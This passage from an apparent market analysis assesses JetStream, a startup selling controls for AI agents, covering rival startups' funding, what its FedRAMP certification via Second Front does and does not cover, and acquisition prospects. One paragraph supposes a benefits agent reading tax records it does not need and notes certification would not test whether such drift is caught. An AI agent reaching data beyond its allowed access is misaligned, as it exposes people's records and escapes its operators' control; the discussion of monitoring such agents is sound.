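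AIR Security competes with JetStream's catalog of verified connectors. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*, writes that AIR's firewall checks MCP servers, plug-ins and agents' "skills" (packaged instructions) for malicious content and excessive permissions. These checks could help against a connector such as postmark-mcp, provided they also examine updates.

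An earlier HiddenLayer feature weakens JetStream's claim to have introduced something new with Clearance. *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) reports that HiddenLayer launched a feature against "multi-step agentic threats" in March, six months before the Clearance announcement. The feature may work quite differently from Clearance, but HiddenLayer had evidently also recognized that harmless steps can add up to a harmful sequence. *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company will spend part of its new funding on securing coding agents.

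Sentra starts from the data instead of the agent. It classifies a company's records and maps which people, accounts and agents can reach them, including through inherited permissions. Riley (2026), in *Sentra raises $150M to control what AI agents can reach*, reports that Sentra also deletes stale, risky data that no agent needs and can remove excessive permissions by itself. It might detect that the support agent's account can open payment details and remove that access, with or without a gateway. This would not prevent a mistaken refund, but Sentra is a strong alternative to JetStream for companies mainly worried about data theft.

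The table compares JetStream with nine of the startups that raised money for related products in 2026.

| Company | Round | Stage | Month | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentra | $150 million | Series C | November | Limits which data agents can reach |
| Neo | $100 million | Not stated | July | Inventory and policy controls for agents |
| HiddenLayer | $100 million | Series B | September | Protects AI systems while they run |
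| Straiker | $64 million | Series A | June | Finds, attacks in tests and monitors agents |
| AIR | $50 million | Not stated | September | Checks agents' skills, plug-ins and connectors |
| Harmonic | $50 million | Series B | October | Checks what staff send to AI tools |
| JetStream | $34 million | Seed | March | Maps, limits and stops agents |
| Pluto | $34 million | After a seed round | October | Blocks risky AI actions |
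| Reco | $30 million | Series B | February | Prevents misuse of agents and data exposure |
| Rein | $25 million | Series A | October | Learns agents' normal behavior |

The other nine companies together raised $603 million, nearly 18 times as much as JetStream. Some of them are several years older and need more money, so the comparison makes JetStream look weaker than it is. JetStream's $34 million was large for a seed round in March, but by November several competitors had far more to spend on engineers and sales staff.

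JetStream's best argument against the specialists is that it covers more of the problem. One product handles the inventory, keys, connectors, budgets and emergency stops. A company that bought each part from a different startup would have to make them work together. In October, Rajamani also told Alspach that JetStream can hold an action until a person approves it, a point the Clearance announcement had left unclear.

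Resellers seem to like this kind of breadth. Justin Tibbs, a vice president at the reseller Presidio, told Alspach that his firm tries to separate startups that will be useful for a long time from those with narrow features, though he wasn't talking about JetStream. Breadth can also mean that no single part is very good. JetStream had around 40 employees in March to build and sell six products, while Harmonic has more than 90 for a narrower job.

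Awards won't help a buyer choose. Redpoint, which named JetStream to its InfraRed 100, owns part of the company. CRN, the trade magazine Alspach writes for, has no stake in JetStream, and its July list of the ten hottest AI security startups doesn't seem to include the company. CRN chose companies for new products and large funding rounds, so the omission isn't evidence that JetStream's software works badly.

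### What the FedRAMP certification covers

JetStream's clearest advantage over many startups is a US government certification. On July 22, 2026, the company announced that its platform had achieved FedRAMP Class D (High) certification through Second Front, which hosts software for government customers. FedRAMP is the federal program for assessing cloud services, so that each agency doesn't have to assess each service from scratch, and Class D is its highest class.

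A FedRAMP assessment covers how a supplier protects its service. Assessors check the service against security requirements, called controls, from a NIST catalog. Loeffler (2026), in *FedRAMP Moderate vs. FedRAMP High*, counts about 125 controls at the Low level, 325 at Moderate and 421 at High. He says the controls added at High are concentrated in access control, identity management, incident response and accountability.

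Loeffler, who works for JetStream, explains why these protections are so important for a product like this. The platform sees whatever sensitive data passes through the agents it governs, so a break-in could expose all of it. An intruder who altered the approvals could let agents do things nobody had allowed. If the platform failed, an agency could lose control of agents that were still running. The certification gives a buyer some reason to think JetStream has guarded against these dangers.

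Certification provides almost no information about whether JetStream catches misbehaving agents. Suppose an agency uses an agent to answer questions about benefits, and the agent starts reading tax records it doesn't need. An assessor would check who can open JetStream's log of that activity, whether the log is encrypted and how quickly the company repairs security flaws. The assessor wouldn't normally plant 50 misbehaving agents and count the alerts, so a well-protected system could pass even if its drift detection missed all 50.

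Even on security, the class means less than JetStream suggests. FedRAMP warns that its classes describe "the level of assurance provided, not the level of security", though Loeffler calls FedRAMP High the "strongest available signal of platform security posture". A Class D supplier has promised to give agencies more detailed and more frequent information about how it runs its service. Some companies with excellent security choose a lower class to avoid the expense.

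Loeffler also argues that an agency shouldn't use a Moderate-level product to govern systems where a breach would be catastrophic. But in its guidance, FedRAMP says Class C is adequate for some high-impact systems if the agency adds suitable protections, and tells agencies not to treat the classes as direct replacements for Low, Moderate and High. A competitor with a Class C certificate might therefore win some of the work Loeffler would reserve for JetStream.

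#### What JetStream inherits from its host

JetStream runs on Game Warden, Second Front's hosting platform, which already had a Class D certification, so JetStream didn't have to build all of the certified system. Second Front's *2F Game Warden* lists what the platform supplies, including network boundaries, identity checks, vulnerability and malware scans, and continuous monitoring. According to Second Front, customers that inherit its certification are responsible only for their own code, access model and data handling. The assessor checks those without retesting the underlying system.

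This arrangement is sensible, because a specialist can probably run secure government hosting better than a small startup. JetStream says it is one of the fastest companies ever to reach Class D, just over a year after its founding, but that speed is less impressive because much of the certified infrastructure was already in place.

It isn't entirely clear what form JetStream's certification takes. Second Front's *2F Game Warden for FedRAMP Solution Brief* (2026) describes three routes:

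- A supplier can inherit Second Front's existing authorization, which requires no agency sponsor.
- It can obtain its own authorization and its own entry in the FedRAMP Marketplace, which requires a sponsor.
- It can show that it meets equivalent requirements without a formal government review.

Loeffler writes that JetStream is available through the Game Warden environment. This is consistent with an inherited authorization, but neither company states which authorization route JetStream took. Second Front lists JetStream at Class D (High) on a page about its customers.

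FedRAMP says the Marketplace is the authoritative place to check. According to its entry for Game Warden, the host has held a Class D certification since August 12, 2025, and had four agency authorizations as of November 2026. The US Air Force is among the agencies that have authorized it. JetStream doesn't seem to have a separate entry, although the company says agencies can get its certification documents through the Marketplace. An agency should ask which entry covers JetStream and which features the assessor examined. The July announcement couldn't have covered Clearance, which JetStream introduced six weeks later.

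Loeffler says the certification lets agencies deploy JetStream "without a separate authorization process". Under FedRAMP's guidance, each agency must still decide whether a service suits its data, settings and tolerance for risk, and document that decision.

Game Warden's certification is of an older type, called Rev5, and will eventually need replacing. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027, but existing ones remain active until at least the end of 2028. Second Front therefore has time to move to the newer system, though JetStream depends on Second Front to do so.

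#### How much the certification is worth in sales

The certification allows JetStream to sell to federal agencies with sensitive systems. Carahsoft, a large government reseller, already offers the product on its page *Jetstream Security Solutions for the Public Sector*, but JetStream hasn't named an agency that uses it. The description of its software as the first "purpose-built AI governance control plane" at this level relies on a narrow definition of the category. In May, FedRAMP's Marketplace already listed products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. CrowdStrike's alone had 36 authorizations.

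Other startups could probably match JetStream's certification. Second Front says a company that builds its own certified system typically needs more than two years and $3 million, while using Game Warden can take as little as 90 days and cut the cost by up to 85%. It says the AI company Cohere took under 90 days. If these figures are right, a competitor could get certified in about three months for $450,000, which is less than half a percent of what Neo raised in July.

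For private companies, a SOC 2 report may soon be more useful than FedRAMP. JetStream says it has completed a SOC 2 Type I audit, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's security controls are suitably designed on a particular date. It is working on Type II, which tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. Like FedRAMP, SOC 2 concerns how JetStream runs its own service, so it doesn't measure how often Clearance blocks the wrong email.

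### Whether JetStream will stay independent

JetStream's founders told Alspach that they weren't looking for a quick exit, and Phipps said they wanted to build "something foundational, something lasting". They may well mean it, but they were speaking to a magazine for resellers, who don't want to train staff on a product that might disappear in a year.

Recent deals show what JetStream might sell for. In 2025, CrowdStrike bought Pangea for a reported $260 million, and F5, which makes software for managing network traffic, announced that it would buy CalypsoAI for $180 million. Both startups protected AI systems. CrowdStrike's January 2026 deals for SGNL and Seraphic were larger, but those companies did more than AI security. The size of the seed investors' stake in JetStream isn't public, so the table assumes 20% and ignores later dilution.

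| Startup | Buyer | Price | What a 20% stake would receive | Return on $34 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGNL | CrowdStrike | $740 million | $148 million | 4.4 times |
| Seraphic | CrowdStrike | $420 million | $84 million | 2.5 times |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | $260 million | $52 million | 1.5 times |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million | $36 million | 1.1 times |

A venture fund that expects most of its investments to fail needs more than 1.1 or 1.5 times its money from the ones that survive, so Redpoint has a reason to support the founders if they want to wait. That could change if Microsoft's product improves quickly or JetStream struggles to raise its next round, because a modest sale would then look much better than running out of money.

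Customers have more to lose from a sale of JetStream than its investors do. If CrowdStrike or a cloud company bought JetStream, the new owner might keep the product working with every supplier, since a single view across many platforms is the main reason to buy the product, or it might gradually favor its own platform. A company that signs a long contract with JetStream should make sure it can export its Blueprints, logs and policies in a format another system can read, and replace the virtual keys without stopping its agents.
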